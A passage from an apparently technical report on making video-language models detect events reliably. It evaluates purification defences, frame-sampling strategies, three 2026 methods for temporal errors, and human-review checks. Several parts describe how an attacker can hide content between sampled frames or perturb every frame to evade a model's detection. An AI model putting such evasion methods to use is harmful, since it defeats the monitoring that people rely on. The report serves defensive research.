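| Combinations of factors and other variation | 54.2% |

On average, LLaVA-Video-32B detected the content in 8.2% of cases and VideoLLaMA3 in 7.9%, while the other three models detected it in 0.1% to 2.4%. The large values in the last row mean that a defence can still make a noticeable difference for a particular model and type of content. A few combinations exceeded 40%, and the ten highest rates were all for content that a single frame can reveal, rather than content that depends on how events unfold.

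Some defences made the evidence harder to recognise. Zhu and colleagues used an image encoder to measure how well the frames matched a description of the content, before and after each defence. The defences improved the match by at most 1.3% and worsened it by up to 29.3%. VideoPure, a diffusion method designed for video, caused the largest losses. It uses the movement between neighbouring frames, but here it received only the 32 sampled frames, which could be seconds apart, so its estimates did not match any real movement. Its average detection rate was 3.4%, compared with 4.2% for the ten defences designed for images.

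These results show that purification is unsuited to cases where the model never receives the evidence or discards it later. The test videos did not depend on small calculated pixel changes, so the results don't show that purification fails against perturbed videos.

Turning off token compression helped more. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the videos with evidence in every frame, keeping the two defences that had worked best on those videos. The average detection rate rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. VideoLLaMA3 gained 28 percentage points on one type of content but lost 4 on another. LLaVA-Video-7B and ShareGPT4Video gained at most 4.2 points on any type, so compression was not their main problem. In the LLaVA models, compression merges each 2 × 2 block of visual tokens into one, so turning it off gives the language model four times as many tokens.

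### Denser, randomised and repeated sampling

The remedy for a missed event is to give the model other frames. Take the earlier example of a ball that falls for one second at an unknown moment in a 64-second video. Each frame pair takes 448 visual tokens, as in the earlier Qwen3-VL example. The coverage formula gives these chances that at least one run receives a frame of the fall:

| Sampling | Visual tokens in total | Chance of receiving the event |
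|---|---|---|
| 16 frames, fixed positions | 3,584 | 25% |
| 16 frames, random starting point | 3,584 | 25% |
| Four runs of 16 frames, random starting points | 14,336 | 68% |
| Four runs of 16 frames, starting one second apart | 14,336 | 100% |
| 64 frames in one run | 14,336 | 100% |

Random starting points make the gaps between sampled frames unpredictable, though they don't improve average coverage. If somebody places the fall between the fixed positions, a fixed sampler misses it every time, while a random one still has a 25% chance of catching it. Random sampling can also defeat a perturbation that covers only the frames an attacker expected the model to receive, but it does much less against an attacker who alters every frame.

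Four staggered runs and one dense run cover the same moments, but they suit different questions. For "Does the ball fall?", one run that shows the fall is enough. For "Does the ball or the cup fall first?", the two events may appear in different staggered runs, in which case no single run shows their order. One dense run includes both events, although some models make worse use of long inputs, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did on *TimeBlind*. The dense run can also take more computation, because a standard attention layer compares tokens with each other. With four times as many tokens, it needs about 16 times as many comparisons as one staggered run, while four staggered runs together need only four times as many.

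Repeated sampling also raises the risk of false alarms. If each run wrongly reports a fall 3% of the time and the errors are independent, at least one of four runs will do so about 11% of the time. A sensible rule is to use extra runs to find possible events, then examine each reported moment with dense sampling.

Slightly shifting which frames are sampled need not reduce accuracy on ordinary videos. Shin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on TempCompass, randomly shifting the 16 sampled frames around their evenly spaced positions. Accuracy was 73.5% with each of two random patterns and 73.4% with even spacing. Individual answers may still have changed, even though the averages were nearly equal. The benchmark's videos have a median length of ten seconds, so the result is weak evidence about long videos with wide gaps between sampled frames.

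### Three defences for errors about time

When the sampled frames do show the order of events, a model can still ignore it. Three methods from 2026 try to correct this. They used different benchmarks, so their gains can't be ranked against each other. MVBench, a general test of video understanding, shows their effect on ordinary tasks:

| Method | Model | Test of order or false events | MVBench | Extra cost |
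|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual reinforcement learning | Qwen3-VL-8B | DyBench pairs: 50.4% to 58.1% | 68.7% to 69.7% | Training |
| Temporal Activation Injection | Qwen3-VL-8B | TVBench: 49.9% to 52.6% | 67.4% to 67.6% | A partial second run per question |
| STEAR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EventHallusion: 63.8% to 67.5% | 58.7% to 61.6% | 1.89 times the response time, measured on LLaVA-Video-7B |

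#### Counterfactual reinforcement learning

Du and colleagues' method, published in May 2026, trains a model on videos together with mirrored or reversed copies. The model generates eight answers to the original and eight to the altered copy. For the original, it earns a reward for the correct answer. For the copy, which nobody has to label, it earns a reward for changing the answer if the alteration should change it, and for keeping the answer otherwise.

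Each reward also includes a bonus that depends on how well the model did on the other version. Suppose a clip shows a door opening. The model gives the right answer 6 times out of 8, and 4 of its 8 answers to the reversed clip differ from "opening". Leaving aside a small reward for using the right format:

- each correct answer to the original earns 1 + 0.3 × 4/8 = 1.15;
- each changed answer to the reversed clip earns 0.5 × (1 + 0.3 × 6/8) = 0.61.

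Two earlier methods used altered videos only to adjust the rewards for answers about the original video. Du and colleagues point out that this adjustment can cancel out. Training subtracts the average reward for a group of answers from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 1.3, 1.3, 0 and 0 give the same result as 1, 1, 0 and 0. Letting the model learn from its answers about the altered video avoids this problem.

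The gains extended to some kinds of video that the training did not include. On DyBench's event-sequence task, which swaps two segments, Qwen3-VL-8B's pair accuracy rose from 59.7% to 70.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data raised it to 66.3%, so the altered videos account for only about 4 of the 11 points. On TimeBlind, where many of the pairs are separately filmed, the strict score rose from 27.8% to 36.0%, compared with 30.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

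Pair accuracy on movement direction rose only from 18.2% to 19.8%, even though training included mirrored videos. The reward may partly explain the small gain. If a car moves left in the original video, the model gets the same reward for answering "up" to the mirrored copy as for answering "right".

#### Temporal Activation Injection

Shin and colleagues' method, from October 2026, works on a trained model without changing its weights. It runs the sampled frames forwards and backwards, then adds the peak difference between the model's internal vectors to later layers of the forward run:

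new vector = old vector + β × w × difference

Here β sets the overall strength and w sets each layer's weight. The backward run can stop at the peak, layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Across the three models whose TempCompass gains were given in an earlier section, the correction raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points on TVBench and by 2.0 to 3.3 on AoTBench, which tests whether models detect the direction of time. MVBench scores changed by 0 to 0.8 points. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B described both a sunrise and its reversal as a sunset, but described each correctly once the correction was applied.

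The method also raised TempCompass accuracy by 1.8 points for two other models, Molmo2-O-7B and Gemma4-12B. Shin and colleagues set the layer weights with videos from TempCompass, but using videos from the other two benchmarks changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

But the correction is weak for any video that looks much the same forwards and backwards. Three of AoTBench's five tasks play a clip followed by its own reversal, so reversing the whole video changes almost nothing. Scores on those tasks barely moved, and the benchmark's gain came from the other two. For the same reason, the method is unlikely to correct errors about speed or duration, and Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on speed fell from 66.6% to 65.1%.

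#### STEAR

Fan and colleagues introduced STEAR in April 2026 to reduce reports of things that the video doesn't show. It intervenes only when the model is very uncertain about its next word. It selects the 10% of visual patches that receive the most attention and feeds them back into the middle layers. It also makes a second prediction in which those patches have lost their order in time, then combines the two:

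final score = 1.75 × score with intact patches − 0.75 × score with scrambled patches

Suppose "before" scores 4.0 with intact patches and 3.8 with scrambled ones, while "after" scores 3.9 and 2.0. The model would normally choose "before". The final scores are 4.15 for "before" and 5.33 for "after", so it now chooses "after", the word whose score depends more on the order of events.

STEAR improved all three models that Fan and colleagues tested on all four of their benchmarks. The largest gain on EventHallusion was for LLaVA-Video-7B, from 46.7% to 54.8%, but it was uneven:

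| Part of EventHallusion | Before | With STEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Entire | 29.8% | 42.1% |
| Misleading | 43.1% | 73.5% |
| Mix | 58.6% | 52.3% |

A model could produce this pattern by rejecting suggested events more often, without perceiving events any better. Reporting separate scores for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no" would help show whether this is the case.

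It is also doubtful that STEAR works by finding the right evidence. When Fan and colleagues replaced the selected patches with random ones, the score was still 54.0%. The reported percentages fit a set of 409 questions, in which case the difference between selected and random patches is three answers. The baseline varies by the same amount, from 46.7% in one comparison to 47.4% in another. Removing the scrambled prediction lowered the score much more, to 47.9%.

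These experiments tested video-language models on new questions and, in some cases, on videos made in new ways. None of the three studies reported results on videos perturbed with calculated noise, so their gains aren't evidence of protection against it. Training on CounterVid's generated clips also improved results on real footage, which suggests that training on varied pairs can help with more than one kind of video.

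### What a deployer can do now

Someone who uses a commercial model can't replace its encoder or change its internal vectors, but can control which video it receives and compare its answers. A practical check has three parts:

1. Ask the same question with several samplings.
2. Reverse the clip and ask again, if it is clear how the answer should respond.
3. Send the clip to a person if the answers disagree.

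If a service always samples one frame per second from the start of the file, the deployer can shift the sampled moments by trimming 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 seconds from the beginning. The deployer would need to check the trimmed part separately if it might contain something important. Slowing the clip down fourfold would be similar to sampling four times as often, but it would change the answers to questions about speed and duration.

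The reversal check requires knowing how the answers for the original and reversed videos should relate. If a door opens once, the answer to "Does the door open or close?" should change when the video is reversed, while the answer to "How many people are there?" should stay the same. Like Temporal Activation Injection, this check is of little use for errors about speed or duration.

Results on DyBench give a rough estimate of how much the reversal check could help. On the benchmark's reversible changes, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.3% of individual videos correctly. It got both videos right in 70.8% of pairs, exactly one right in 25.0%, and neither in 4.2%. If the deployer accepts an answer only when the model names an action for the original and the opposite action for the reversal, the check would catch every pair with one error. It would miss a pair with two errors only if the model had swapped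 the actions. At most 4.2 out of 75 accepted pairs, or about 6%, would be wrong, compared with about 17% of individual answers without the check. A person would have to review 25% to 29% of the clips, including some for which the model's original answer was right.

The check is much weaker if a model makes consistent mistakes. A model that confuses left and right will answer "left" for a car moving right and "right" for the mirrored copy, so the answers change as expected even though both are wrong. On DyBench's movement-direction task, Qwen3-VL-8B got both videos wrong in 36.6% of pairs, twice as many as it got completely right. Several samplings can also give the same false answer, for example if an attacker has perturbed every frame.

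The reviewer should watch the original clip, replaying it if needed, and answer before seeing the model's answer. If the model reported an event in only one run, the reviewer also needs the time range that run covered. Because consistent errors pass these checks, a person should also review a random sample of the clips on which all the answers agreed. If 270 of a day's 1,000 clips produced disagreements, reviewing 5% of the other 730 would add about 37 clips. If the reviewer found errors in 4 of them, the deployer could estimate that roughly 80 wrong answers had passed the checks that day, though the estimate would be very uncertain because the sample is so small.
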